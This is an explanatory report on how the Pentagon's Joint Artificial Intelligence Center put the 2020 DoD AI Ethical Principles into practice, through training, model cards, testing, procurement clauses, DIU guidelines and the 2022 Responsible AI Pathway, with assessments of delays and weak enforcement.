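# How the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center put the DoD AI Ethical Principles into practice

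## The five principles and the job the JAIC was given

The US Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since September 2025, adopted five AI Ethical Principles in February 2020. They commit the DoD to military AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, in both combat and non-combat uses. The DoD made its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) responsible for coordinating their implementation, a job the JAIC kept until the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) absorbed the center in 2022.

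In October 2016 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel from business, universities and non-profit organisations that advises the department's leaders, urged the DoD to set up a central, well-funded organisation for applied AI research. Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan created the JAIC by memorandum on June 27, 2018, according to *JAIC*, a commentary from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Its director in early 2020 was Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan. *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles* (Klare, 2020) describes the JAIC as the Pentagon's lead agency for applying AI to military purposes and puts the fiscal 2021 budget request for the JAIC and Project Maven, a related programme, at $800 million.

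### Why the DoD wanted principles

DoD Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human input. It does not address AI as such, or any AI outside weapons, which left a gap in policy because the department also expected to use AI in logistics, maintenance, medical care and personnel decisions. In its 2018 AI strategy, the DoD promised guiding principles. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, the yearly law that sets defence policy, Congress required a senior official to coordinate the department's AI work and help develop ethical and legal policies for it. Deputy Secretary David Norquist gave that role to the JAIC's director in October 2019, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Efforts Disorganized* (2019) reported.

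The department also needed the technology industry's support. In 2018 employee protests led Google to drop out of Project Maven, which used algorithms to interpret aerial images from conflict zones. Jack Shanahan said in February 2020 that the principles were helping to regain the industry's support, according to *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, an Associated Press report published by PBS.

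### The Board's study

In July 2018, the DoD asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose principles for AI. The Board's *AI Principles* of October 2019 drew on input from more than 100 experts and almost 200 pages of public comments. Its supporting document describes the process. About 25 organisations inside the DoD joined a monthly working group, which also included officials from partner countries. Invited experts met at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford between January and April 2019. A government shutdown forced the Board to cancel the public session planned for Harvard, so the public could speak only at the other two.

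The guests included a critic, Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as well as Dario Amodei, then research director at OpenAI, and Yann LeCun of Facebook. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians closely questioned how a draft would affect operations. The Board also ran a tabletop exercise and a classified "red team" session, in which participants attack a plan to find its weaknesses. Defense Daily's *Defense Innovation Board Approves New Ethical Guidelines For Military AI* (2019) reported that the Board approved the text at Georgetown University on October 31, 2019, and that the text called for an "off switch" for operational systems.

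### What each principle means for a real system

The adopted text, published in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, gives each principle one sentence. The Board's supporting document is a better guide to practice, but the Board only advises the DoD and does not speak for it.

The *Responsible* principle requires DoD personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. With software that scans aerial imagery for possible targets, for example, identifiable people must answer for its design, purchase and testing, and a commander who relies on it needs enough training and information to recognise when it may be wrong. The Board also wanted commanders to have time to back out of an escalating fight. It suggested limits on the force a system may use, comparable to the circuit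 breakers that halt stock trading when prices hit a preset threshold.

*Equitable* commits the department to "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". The Board gave the example of promotions, where a model trained on biased personnel records could repeat that bias in new decisions. The service using it would have to check the data and the results, and give its members a way to dispute an evaluation. The Board avoided the word "fair" because the DoD seeks an unfair advantage in combat. It also considered some bias desirable, since a targeting system should favour targeting enemy combatants and avoid targeting civilians.

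The *traceable* principle requires that the relevant staff understand how a system works and how its developers made it, and that its methods, data sources and documentation be open to audit. For a model that recognises vehicles, the developer would record where the training images came from, how people labelled them and which uses would be inappropriate. The Board mentioned two formats that technology companies were already trying out. A datasheet describes a dataset, and a model card is a short standard document that records what a trained model is for, what data went into it and how it performed. Once the system is in service, logs would show who used it and why.

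To be *Reliable*, a system needs explicit, well-defined uses, and the DoD must test it within those uses for as long as it is in service. If the Army had trained the vehicle model on desert images and then wanted to use it over forest, it would have to define the new use and test again. Models that keep learning after deployment are harder to test, because the version in the field drifts away from the version that passed. The Board conceded that traditional testing is insufficient for some of these systems. It also thought that the effort spent on assurance should match the stakes, and that a system that put no life, well-being or property at risk might need none.

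The *governable* principle requires engineers to build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that can be disengaged or deactivated if they behave in unintended ways. For example, a network-defence tool would need a working shutdown if it began cutting off friendly units. Ideally it would also detect that it was operating outside the conditions it was designed for, then halt or refer the matter to a human operator. The Board warned that interruption is difficult to engineer for systems that keep learning, because it can distort what they learn.

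### What the DoD changed in the Board's wording

| Principle | Board's proposal, October 2019 | Adopted text, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" are responsible for "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" | "DoD personnel" are responsible for "development, deployment, and use" |
| Equitable | "avoid unintended bias" that would "inadvertently cause harm to persons" | "minimize unintended bias" |
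| Traceable | "technical experts" understand the technology | "relevant personnel" understand it |
| Reliable | "safety, security, and robustness" | "safety, security, and effectiveness" |
| Governable | avoid "unintended harm or disruption"; "human or automated disengagement or deactivation"; "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | avoid "unintended consequences"; "the ability to disengage or deactivate"; "unintended behavior" |

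Dropping "outcomes" probably weakened the principle the most. The Board's wording would have held people responsible for what the system went on to do, even if they had followed every procedure. The adopted sentence ties responsibility to building, deploying and using it. The legal effect may be small, because the law of war and military justice apply either way, but under the principle alone a programme manager has less to answer for. The phrase "DoD personnel" also leaves out the contractors who write much of the software.

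In *Equitable*, the DoD replaced "avoid" with "minimize", a less strict aim that tolerates some remaining bias, though the Board itself accepted that every system contains some form of bias. The DoD also deleted the reference to harm, which extended the principle to bias that hurts nobody.

"Relevant personnel" is broader than "technical experts" and could include commanders, operators and lawyers, but the adopted text doesn't specify who counts as relevant. In *Reliable*, the adopted text replaces "robustness" with "effectiveness". Effectiveness means that a system does its job, while robustness means that it keeps doing so when the inputs are unusual or hostile. The requirement for security still covers part of what was lost in that change.

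*Governable* drew the most attention. Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020) described the Board's version as a compromise on whether to require a way for humans to switch systems off. The Board explained in a footnote to its supporting document that the DoD may already use non-AI systems that it cannot turn off or call back after a certain point, and that a higher bar for AI could constrain it. The adopted wording does not specify whether a person or a machine does the switching off. The practical difference is smaller than it looks, because the Board's version allowed either and so already permitted a design with only an automatic cut-off. The Washington Times (2020) reported a blanket policy that a human monitor could override AI at all times, but neither the Board's version nor the adopted one contains such a policy.

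Dropping "escalatory" removed the only mention of a danger the Board had discussed at length, that opposing AI systems would react to each other faster than leaders could intervene. "Unintended consequences" is broader than "harm or disruption", so it gives testers less guidance on what to look for.

Shanahan attributed most of the differences to lawyers making the language appropriate for the department, and said the final text kept "the spirit and intent" of the Board's proposal, Navy Times reported. He cited "relevant personnel" as an example of the DoD going further than the Board. This official explanation accounts for one broadening of the text but no specific deletion. The lawyers also made the wording firmer by changing the Board's "should" to "will".

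### What a coordinator could and could not do

Defense Secretary Mark Esper signed the principles on February 21, 2020. The department announced them on February 24 and named the JAIC the "focal point for coordinating implementation". When it reaffirmed the principles in 2021, it gave February 21, 2020 as their adoption date (Department of Defense, 2021).

The Board had attached twelve recommendations to its proposal, and addressed four of them to the JAIC:

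- advise the Secretary of Defense on how to issue the principles formally, so that they would last;
- draw up a taxonomy of the DoD's uses of AI by ethical, safety and legal risk, to speed mature technology into low-risk uses and direct scrutiny at the rest;
- assess whether the department was implementing the principles properly, as part of the oversight review that Congress had required;
- hold an annual conference on AI safety, security and robustness, with outside voices.

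The other eight went to offices outside the JAIC. The Board wanted the deputy secretary to set up a senior steering committee, the military services and other components to train their own people, and the research and testing offices to produce benchmarks and better test methods.

Much of the authority needed to carry out the principles therefore lay outside the JAIC, whose mandate used verbs such as "coordinate" and "work with". A coordinator can call meetings, draft guidance, offer training and report on progress. Coordination alone did not let the JAIC order the Navy to pay for extra tests, make an Army contracting officer insert a clause, or stop the Air Force from fielding a system that did not meet the principles. For that, it needed the services' consent or an order from someone with authority over both the JAIC and the services.

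The research organisation RAND had identified the weakness in December 2019, before the principles existed. It found that the DoD had failed to give the JAIC "visibility, authorities, and resource commitments", as Breaking Defense reported. Visibility was a practical problem because DoD budgets did not account for AI when it formed a small part of a larger platform. Norquist's designation of the JAIC's director came too late for RAND to consider, but it again conferred responsibility for coordination. *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021), RAND's summary of its findings, still recommended bringing authorities and resources into line with the department's AI mission. The DoD inspector general (2020) reached a compatible view in a June 2020 audit, which credited the JAIC with adopting ethical principles and listed further steps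 it should take to meet its governance responsibilities.

### The criticism at adoption

The best-known objection came from Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare and who had taken part in the Board's expert sessions. "I worry that the principles are a bit of an ethics-washing project," she told the Associated Press, in a report Fortune published as *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020). She added that the word "appropriate" was open to many interpretations. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) argued more broadly that the text set no restrictions on how the military could use AI in war and gave no information on how anyone would reduce bias. For Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond whom the Board had also consulted, a key test was whether the principles would spread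 beyond the United States.

Shanahan answered that the principles were deliberately broad, to avoid binding soldiers to specific restrictions that could become outdated. The Board had defended "appropriate" with a similar argument, which it borrowed from US diplomats' 2016 comments on autonomous weapons. The diplomats said the right amount of human judgment depends on what the weapon does, how near civilians are and how the operator controls it, so no single standard fits. This is a fair defence of a one-sentence principle, but it also supports much of Suchman's point, because the principle gives very little guidance until somebody writes down what is appropriate for a given class of system.

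The officials largely agreed with their critics about enforcement. According to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles*, they said that the DoD would not field capabilities that failed to meet the principles, but that much of the implementation work lay ahead. An AI Executive Steering Group, whose members they declined to name, was to provide more specific guidance. Shanahan wanted "non-obligatory language in contracts" asking companies how they planned to follow the principles. "I'm not suggesting enforcement at the beginning of it," he said. He had already hired an AI ethicist for the JAIC, and he promised procurement guidance, technological safeguards, organisational controls, risk mitigation strategies and training.

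Esper's memo, meanwhile, paired the principles with a call to "accelerate the adoption of AI", as Military Times' *The Pentagon promises to use artificial intelligence for good, not evil* (2020) reported. An office under that instruction could easily produce courses and documents without ever slowing a project down. Four questions help to tell the difference at each later step:

1. Did the DoD announce it?
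2. Did the DoD deliver it, and when?
3. Does public evidence show that anyone used it?
4. Did it change a decision about a system, for instance by delaying, altering or cancelling one?

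## Training staff, documenting projects and changing how AI was bought

### The Champions pilot

The JAIC started by training its own staff. In late April 2020, two months after Esper signed the principles, it launched the Responsible AI Champions pilot, a course for 15 employees led by Alka Patel, its head of AI ethics policy. The group included people from human resources, acquisition, planning and budgeting, and the mission teams, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Jane Pinelis, the head of testing and evaluation, also took part, according to FedScoop's *How the DOD is developing its AI ethics guidance*.

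The course lasted nine weeks. The JAIC (2020) described an initial training followed by weekly sessions, in which specialists from several fields combined teaching with case studies and group discussion. Patel wanted participants to relate the principles to their own jobs and the center's mission, so she avoided a lecture series. A contracting specialist, for example, might ask what evidence of testing to request from a vendor. The Champions were then to teach their colleagues, help turn the principles into engineering practice and inform policy. FedScoop's *JAIC launches pilot for implementing new DOD AI ethics principles* compared the model to a pilot at Microsoft.

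In a general update on its work, the JAIC (2020) also described the Champions as "eyes and ears on the ground" who would help raise questions and problems. That could have mattered a good deal, because a coordinator with no power over other people's projects depends on insiders to report trouble. But the JAIC's accounts of the pilot mention no concern that a Champion raised and no project that changed as a result. The center declared the pilot a success and cited very positive feedback from participants, but it published no measured effect on projects. The 15 participants already worked at the office in charge of the principles, so their feedback is weak evidence that the course would work elsewhere.

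In Nextgov's *How the Pentagon's AI Center Aims to Advance 'Responsible AI Literacy' in 2021* (2021), Patel set out a plan to take the programme to the rest of the DoD in spring 2021, in a different format, and to build a network of Champions across the department who could report back on policy. This second pilot probably never ran. No report of a launch has come to light, and the Department of Defense's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (RAI)* (2022), a September fact sheet on the department's progress, does not mention one. The idea of Champions reappeared in the Pathway in June 2022.

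Some ethics training reached people outside the JAIC as part of general AI courses. The fact sheet describes pilot courses for acquisition staff, generals and admirals, senior civilians and data scientists, each with a responsible AI component whose breadth and depth depended on the job. It gives no attendance figures or results. Megan Lamberth, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), told Nextgov that she expected bureaucratic resistance to the JAIC's ethics work, partly because many people in the department knew little about AI. Wider training was the obvious way to address that lack of knowledge.

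The JAIC's other link to the department was the Responsible AI Subcommittee, which Patel's team launched in March 2020. It brought together about 50 people from all the major DoD components and met monthly through the year, according to the JAIC's *The AI Ethics Journey Will Hit New Heights in 2021*. This gave the center regular contact with services it could not command. The JAIC said only that the group worked on policy and governance processes, so there is no public record of it making a decision about a system.

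### Project Salus and the model card

The JAIC first tried out a model card on Project Salus, an emergency COVID-19 project. In late March 2020 the center began work on a dashboard to help US Northern Command, which is responsible for the defence of North America, and the National Guard see where critical supplies might run short. Government Executive's *The Pentagon Will Use AI to Predict Panic Buying, COVID-19 Hotspots* (2020) described how the team combined public data, such as the census, with commercial data, including records of which products left store shelves and when. The team started with ventilators, masks and other medical supplies, then turned to food. Salus could make predictions for the whole country, a zip code or, in some cases, a single store, and it fed them into systems that planners already used.

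Nand Mulchandani, the JAIC's chief technology officer, said the team looked for buying trends and did not track individuals' purchases. FCW's *Pentagon looks to expand JAIC's supply chain pilot* (2020) reported that Northern Command and the National Guard Bureau had tested the platform by May 2020, and that the JAIC was looking for partners to take it over.

Consider what a model card could record for a model that predicts which stores will run out of food:

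- The card would name the sources of the sales data and the weeks they covered, so that an auditor could trace a prediction back to its origins. This serves the *traceable* principle.
- It would state that the developers built the model for a pandemic. Anyone who wanted to use it for ordinary military logistics would then know that they had a new use to define and test, as *Reliable* requires.
- If the retailers had few rural stores, the card would warn planners that the model might miss rural shortages, which is a concern under *Equitable*.

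A card does much less for the other two principles, since it neither makes a commander exercise judgment nor switches anything off.

The second entry would have mattered for Salus, which Mulchandani hoped would become a supply and logistics platform for all the services. A JAIC spokesman also called Salus a prototype for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a programme to link weapons, vehicles and personnel digitally. Because Salus was a forecasting tool trained on panic buying, it would have needed fresh tests before either use.

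The JAIC delivered the card, tried it on a real project and wanted every project to use one. Its account does not reproduce the card or report any change to Salus because of it. The JAIC's *Enabling AI with Data Cards* (2021) described data cards, which are related documents that cover a dataset's contents, intended uses, labelling and validation, along with a model's performance, biases and ethical issues. In September 2021 the center had only recently adopted data cards and was still developing the workflow for them. Its data scientists were using publicly available data to train test models and generate the cards automatically. Documentation was not yet a routine part of the JAIC's projects a year and a half after the DoD adopted the principles.

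### Harms, risks and checkpoints

The JAIC also planned a harms analysis and a risk assessment for use throughout a system's life. It wanted to build both, with matching checkpoints, into the Joint Common Foundation, its shared platform for developing AI. The checkpoints could help make up for the center's lack of authority by holding up a project until its team had completed the analysis, so the JAIC would not have to persuade a service each time. But they could apply only to teams that used the platform, and the platform did not last. The JAIC described the checkpoints as a plan and gave no example of one that had stopped or altered a project.

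The risk taxonomy that the Board had requested does not appear to have reached project teams by the end of 2022. The Defense Innovation Unit, the DoD office that buys prototypes from commercial technology firms, was still reporting that there was no systematic way to decide how much review a project needed. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* recommended that the DoD publish a simple screening tool. Without one, a low-risk maintenance model could take as much of reviewers' time as a system that put lives at risk, which the Board had wanted to avoid.

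### Turning the principles into tests

Pinelis said in August 2020 that ethical requirements are "very qualitative" and that her team had to turn them into objective, quantifiable criteria that each product could pass or fail. For a model that recognises vehicles, one criterion might be a limit on how far its error rate could rise from one type of terrain to another. Route Fifty's *JAIC to expand ethics team* (2020) reported that the JAIC had bought test harnesses, software that let vendors submit a model and get results back, hoping that vendors could fix problems quickly. Once a model was good enough, testers would examine how it worked inside a larger system, how people worked with it and how it performed in operational conditions.

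Pinelis told FedScoop that summer that few JAIC programmes were mature enough to go through every type of test. Mulchandani said people still did much of the testing by hand because there weren't enough tools. The JAIC created a test and evaluation framework, according to the *AI Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary Report* from NIST, the US standards agency. But the application of responsible AI was "still at a nascent stage" in March 2022, according to CNAS's *Putting Principles into Practice* (2022).

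By July 2022 Pinelis was chief of AI assurance at the CDAO, and the aim had changed. The CDAO's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022) warned that there would be no universal numerical thresholds on which to base requirements for responsible AI. Each programme would instead have to build an assurance case, a documented argument that uses several kinds of evidence to show how the programme has reduced its risks. The frameworks and tools for this were still in preparation. The office also said that the DoD could not assume that any AI programme had successfully implemented responsible AI, even outside combat.

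The change was sensible, because no single score could show that someone had exercised "appropriate" judgment. It also made the principles harder to enforce, because an expert now had to decide whether an argument was good enough, whereas a tester could fail a system for missing a threshold. The CDAO acknowledged that such experts were scarce. Pinelis had said in 2020 that she did not expect the DoD to move AI far beyond streamlining tedious work until it could measure and test compliance with the principles. Public accounts of her team's work do not identify a system that the DoD held back for that reason.

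### The principles in contracts

Procurement gave the JAIC more leverage, because companies that wanted its contracts had a reason to meet its conditions. In spring 2020, the center requested proposals for its Joint Warfighting initiative and included the principles in the statement of work, which sets out what the contractor must do. A JAIC spokesman told FedScoop that the policy team would advise vendors on the areas where it expected them to comply. This was firmer than the "non-obligatory language" Shanahan had suggested in February. But the JAIC did not publish the request and would not share its guidance to contractors, so outsiders could not tell whether bidders had to do more than acknowledge the principles.

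Later that year the JAIC held a workshop with the World Economic Forum on how to bring AI ethics into procurement, but reported no specific outcome. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021, which became law on January 1, 2021, gave the JAIC its own purchasing authority and called for an assessment of the DoD's ability to buy ethically developed AI, as Nextgov reported. The JAIC could now set conditions on its own contracts, but still not on the Army's or the Navy's.

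The JAIC took two further steps in the summer of 2021 through Tradewind, its programme and marketplace for buying AI. The first was a request for information, open from June 22 to July 14, which followed Hicks's RAI memo of May 26. The JAIC's *Request for Information (RFI) Release* (2021) invited companies, academics, non-profit groups and individuals to describe tools and services in nine categories, from governance assessment to education and research. The center wanted to learn what the market offered and to identify experts for later work. Such a request places no obligation on vendors and does not commit the government to buy anything.

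In July the JAIC announced a pilot of a procurement review meant to ensure that the AI it bought followed the principles. Helfrich (2021) reports in *AI procurement process piloted by JAIC to establish ethical use in DoD* that the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on certifying AI, supported the pilot. The plan was to develop the basic procedures through Tradewind and give vendors clear expectations.

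No published results of the pilot are known, and there is no public evidence that the pilot's review affected a purchase. The DoD's September 2022 fact sheet still described the JAIC as identifying "entry points" for responsible AI in the purchasing process, although the CDAO had absorbed the JAIC by then. The fact sheet did not give the number of purchases reviewed or name a vendor that had to change its product.

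### The DIU's guidelines

The DIU, which was not part of the JAIC, produced more practical guidelines. Vendors had been asking how to align their proposals with the principles, so in March 2020 the DIU began developing a method and trying it on its own prototype projects. On November 15, 2021, it published the 33-page guidelines, written with researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They consist largely of worksheet questions for vendors, DoD customers and DIU programme managers, with one worksheet for each of three phases.

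In the planning phase, the team defines the task, the measure of success and the baseline performance the new system has to beat. It also identifies the people the system could affect and models how it could harm them. During development, while engineers write and evaluate the code, the team deals with the effects of flawed data and plans how to audit the system. After deployment, it checks that new data have not degraded performance, reassesses possible harms and carries out quality control. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly: Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021) listed predictive health, underwater autonomy, predictive maintenance and supply chain analysis among the DIU projects that used the guidelines.

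One of the worked examples involved a project at Quantifind, a data analytics company. The team had to consider whether to use a larger language model, which could improve performance but also introduce biases and irregular results. They also learned to keep measuring both the individual models and the whole system, since a component can do well by itself and still contribute to a poor final result. Quantifind's *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department's "Ethical Principles for AI"* praises the guidelines for mirroring many of the company's existing practices. This suggests that they may have changed less at Quantifind than they would at a company with weaker habits.

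The guidelines allow for a decision not to build a system. Bryce Goodman, who co-wrote them, acknowledged that it might be impossible to deploy some proposed national security systems responsibly, and that the guidelines could not reliably fix biased data or a badly chosen algorithm. Critics noted that the guidelines did not address autonomous weapons. The 960th Cyberspace Wing's *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'* noted that the DIU wrote them specifically for its own programmes. The DIU gave copies to several civilian agencies, but that did not oblige the Army or the Air Force to use them.

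The DIU's unusually frank 2022 review contains the best public evidence that any of this early work was used. Eleven vendors with active prototypes tried the guidelines that year. Some gave answers so short that reviewers could not judge whether the programme complied. One was reluctant to explain how it checked for unintended bias because it feared revealing commercial secrets. The DIU overcame this by promising confidentiality and explaining that it needed a description of the metrics, not the source code. A worksheet took roughly two to six hours at each stage, and the DIU advised programme managers to include the work in the initial contract so that vendors could price it.

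Monitoring after deployment was the weakest part. DoD customers rarely budgeted for it and often lacked the staff or tools to check a vendor's performance, so they relied on the vendor to monitor itself. To the DIU's knowledge, nobody in the defence establishment had yet audited a deployed AI system. This is a serious gap because the *traceable* principle calls for auditable methods and the *reliable* principle calls for testing across a system's whole life.

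The DIU found that companies that understood responsible AI well also tended to perform better overall. This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers 11 vendors and the DIU published no figures, but it gives buyers a practical reason to ask about responsible AI before choosing a supplier. The DIU also considered a project's review successful if the team had raised and documented the issues, even if it had not resolved them. By that standard, a project could complete every worksheet and go ahead unchanged. The review does not mention any project that the DIU delayed or cancelled because of the guidelines.

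### What the GAO found in 2023

The GAO, the audit body of Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023) that the DoD had no department-wide guidance for buying AI and no timeline for producing any. The Army, Navy and Air Force had no guidance of their own either. The GAO found useful advice in Tradewind's templates and the DIU's worksheets, for instance on negotiating access to data, but classed both as informal resources because neither set policy that buyers had to follow. An Army official told the GAO that, without guidance, Army commands could approach procurement as they saw fit.

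An official in the DoD's acquisition office told the GAO that the DoD had paused drafting department-wide guidance because of the CDAO's creation, until the new office had a clear plan. The GAO also asked 13 companies how they bought AI and drew 31 factors from their answers, including whether a system was ethical, who would own the data and how to avoid dependence on one supplier. It recommended that the DoD write guidance with these factors in mind, and that each of the three military departments then write its own. The DoD agreed to all four recommendations.

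All of the GAO's recommendations are open. The GAO lists the main one as partially addressed, based on a progress note from May 2025, when the CDAO had drafted a decision-making aid that was under internal review. The three recommendations to the military departments are open because each depends on the department-wide guidance, although the Air Force had hoped to finish its part by January 2026.

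Meanwhile, the DoD has been trying to buy faster. Its Replicator initiative of August 2023 aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, which usually takes several years. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) examined how the DoD's principles and guidance, including the Pathway's call for standard contract language, apply to such purchases. They concluded that it "remains unclear" how the guidance could work on such short timelines.

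## How the department-wide guidance was ordered, delayed and published

### Why the JAIC needed guidance for the whole department

The JAIC's courses, model cards and contract reviews reached only a small part of the DoD's work on AI. Marine Corps Lieutenant General Michael Groen, then the JAIC's director, said in June 2021 that most AI for specific systems was "service-developed or service-led", Defense Daily reported. The JAIC's fifteen Champions could have followed only a few of the DoD's AI projects. The department's first inventory, from April 2021, listed 685, according to a February 2022 GAO report, although it left out classified work and drew only on research and procurement budgets.

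The GAO also found that most of the AI meant for combat was still in development, so guidance could still influence its design. Adding a shutdown mechanism or reconstructing a dataset's history is harder once a system is in use.

In September 2020 the JAIC wanted to give everyone from contracting officers to software developers a "shared vocabulary" for ethics, FedScoop reported. If a contracting officer asks for "reliable" software and a developer promises it, both need to mean the same thing, such as a given error rate under given conditions. The JAIC planned a guide that would explain the five principles and describe how they applied to any AI, from office software to lethal weapons. It expected employees across the department to have the guide within six months. About a year after the DoD adopted the principles, Patel said that much of the work was "not something we can solve alone",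 according to MeriTalk.

### The RAI memo

On May 26, 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks gave the services the order that the JAIC could not. Her Department of Defense memorandum, the RAI memo, went to the Pentagon's senior leaders, the combatant commanders and the heads of the defence agencies. It reaffirmed the principles for all of the department's AI, "of any scale", and set six tenets for carrying them out:

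- governance, meaning oversight and accountability within each component and across the department;
- warfighter trust, which service members were to gain through training and through tests that included real-time monitoring and user feedback;
- the product and acquisition lifecycle, meaning tools and policies for managing risk from development through purchase and use;
- requirements validation, or writing responsible AI into the formal statements of what a new system must do;
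- a responsible AI ecosystem, meaning cooperation with other agencies, universities, companies and allies;
- the workforce, including recruitment, training and retention.

Hicks kept the JAIC as coordinator and gave its director four tasks to coordinate through a new RAI Working Council. The first was to set up the council and train its members with material from the Champions pilot. The council then had to write the Pathway, a department-wide plan with actions, timelines and, where applicable, metrics. It also had to work out which skills the department needed, and recommend ways to bring responsible AI into purchasing requirements and supply-chain checks.

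The members were to be colonels, Navy captains or civilians of similar rank. They would come from the military departments, the Joint Staff, Special Operations Command and 13 other offices, including those responsible for testing, budgets, legal advice and privacy. This gave many of the offices that would have to do the work a role in planning it, but probably also slowed the drafting because so many had to agree on the text.

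The memo put the JAIC in a stronger position than before, because the services now had to take part. But the four tasks required them only to supply people and help write plans. None required a service to test a particular system against the principles or to hold one back.

### Deadlines and delivery

The memo gave most of its deadlines as a number of days from signature, which the table converts into dates.

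| Item | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance for the whole department (the JAIC's own target) | February 2021 | The JAIC missed the target |
| Components name their council representatives | June 9, 2021 | The council was at work by September 2021; the date of the appointments is not public |
| The JAIC trains the representatives | Within 30 days of their appointment | No public record of delivery |
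| First version of the Pathway | August 24, 2021 | The JAIC briefed Hicks in late August |
| Report on acquisition | September 23, 2021 | No public record of delivery |
| Presentation on the workforce | October 1, 2021 | No public record of delivery |
| Final Pathway | October 23, 2021, later revised to December 15 | The DoD published it on June 22, 2022 |

The Department of Defense's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022) came out about 16 months after the JAIC's own target, eight months after Hicks's deadline and six months after the revised one. Hicks had allowed 150 days, but it took 392. Judging by the title of the official file, she signed it on June 15, a week before its release.

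The first version was roughly on time. According to FedScoop's *JAIC completes draft of AI ethics implementation guidance*, the JAIC gave no details of what it had presented to Hicks, and a spokesman said the council would deliver the final text on schedule. The acquisition report and workforce presentation were internal, so the lack of a public record is only weak evidence that the council failed to deliver them.

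Patel left on October 1, 2021, the day the workforce presentation was due and three weeks before the deadline for the final Pathway. FedScoop's *DOD's AI ethics lead Alka Patel departs* reported that she had led the ethics work for 20 months and focused on the draft guidance, which was unfinished when she left. Sunmin Kim became her interim replacement.

The public record does not establish why the Pathway was late, and the timing of Patel's departure does not show that it caused the delay. A reorganisation may explain part of the delay. Hicks announced the JAIC's successor office in December 2021, and the published Pathway puts that office in charge. But the announcement came too late to explain the missed October deadline.

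### How the Pathway works

The guide the JAIC described in 2020 was meant to help a contracting officer or developer apply each principle to the system they were working on. The published 47-page Pathway instead mostly assigns offices the job of producing policies, tools and courses that would provide this help, so much of the practical guidance still had to be written.

Under the plan, the CDAO sets common policy and builds shared tools, while the Army, Navy, Air Force and other components apply them to their own projects. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon reaches important waypoint in long journey toward adopting 'responsible AI'*, David Spirk, a former DoD chief data officer who helped set up the CDAO, praised this "modest centralization" of testing and leadership.

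Each component has an RAI lead, who is the link between its projects and the CDAO. According to FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022), the leads had to report any significant barriers to meeting the requirements, such as inadequate hardware or software, within six months of the plan's approval. Within a year, they also had to report exemplary uses of AI, best practices, ways systems had failed and methods of reducing risk. Diane Staheli, the CDAO's responsible AI chief, was to lead the work, and Pinelis was to provide executive-level guidance.

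The Pathway divides the work into 64 lines of effort, numbered tasks assigned to named offices. The first digit of each number gives the tenet, so 3.1.1 belongs to the third, on products and acquisition. Governance has 16 lines of effort, warfighter trust 10, products and acquisition 9, requirements validation 4, the ecosystem 12 and the workforce 13. The tasks vary too much in size for these counts to show priorities. One is to compile a list of research gaps for the White House, while others would require changes to purchasing across the department.

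Hicks had asked for timelines, but few of the 64 tasks have dates. FCW described the tenets as having estimated timelines, which give outsiders little basis for calling a particular task late. One of the clearer deadlines is for reporting barriers, which was due in mid-December 2022, counting from June 15.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's long-awaited 'Responsible AI' pathway highlights flexibility, 'trust'* reports that the council defended its loose design by writing that responsible AI would not succeed with "rigid, one-size-fits-all requirements", because needs vary with the maturity of the technology and the context of its use. This is reasonable for methods, since a payroll tool and a targeting aid need different tests. But it is a poor reason to leave out dates, because an office can choose its own method and still have a deadline.

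### The tasks that matter most

The plan's line of effort 6.3.1 provides for annual Champions training across the department. This would extend the JAIC's pilot to the services that build most of the AI. An annual course would also reach new staff, which matters because the department regularly moves its officers between posts. But training alone would not give a Champion the power to delay a project.

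The most concrete of the five is line 3.1.1, which covers standard contract language. The CDAO was to build an acquisition toolkit with criteria for evaluating AI, guidance for companies on meeting the principles, and model clauses. Breaking Defense listed the subjects of the clauses:

- independent government testing of the AI;
- immediate remedies if the DoD cannot use a vendor's product in line with the principles;
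- training and documentation from the vendor;
- monitoring of the product's performance;
- the data that the vendor must hand over, and the government's rights to it.

Suppose the Army buys a model that recognises vehicles, and it starts to mistake farm trucks for military ones. Under such clauses, government testers could run the model on their own images, and the Army could demand a prompt fix and examine the vendor's documentation for the cause. Without the clauses, the Army might have to negotiate for these rights after the sale. However, a template clause binds a vendor only once a contracting officer puts it in a contract.

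Line 1.1.6 provides for a channel for reporting concerns about AI. An analyst who noticed that a model performed badly on one group of people could then raise the problem outside the team under pressure to deliver the model. The JAIC had hoped that its Champions would do something similar. How well the channel works depends on whether the person who receives a report can pause a project and whether people who report are protected from retaliation.

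Two further tasks deal with weapons and other combat systems. Under line 1.4.1, the CDAO and other offices were to explore whether the DoD needed a procedure to check that its warfighting capabilities were consistent with the principles. More than two years after adopting the principles, the department had not decided whether anyone should formally review combat systems against them. The offices were only asked to consider the question, so they could have completed the task by deciding that no review was necessary.

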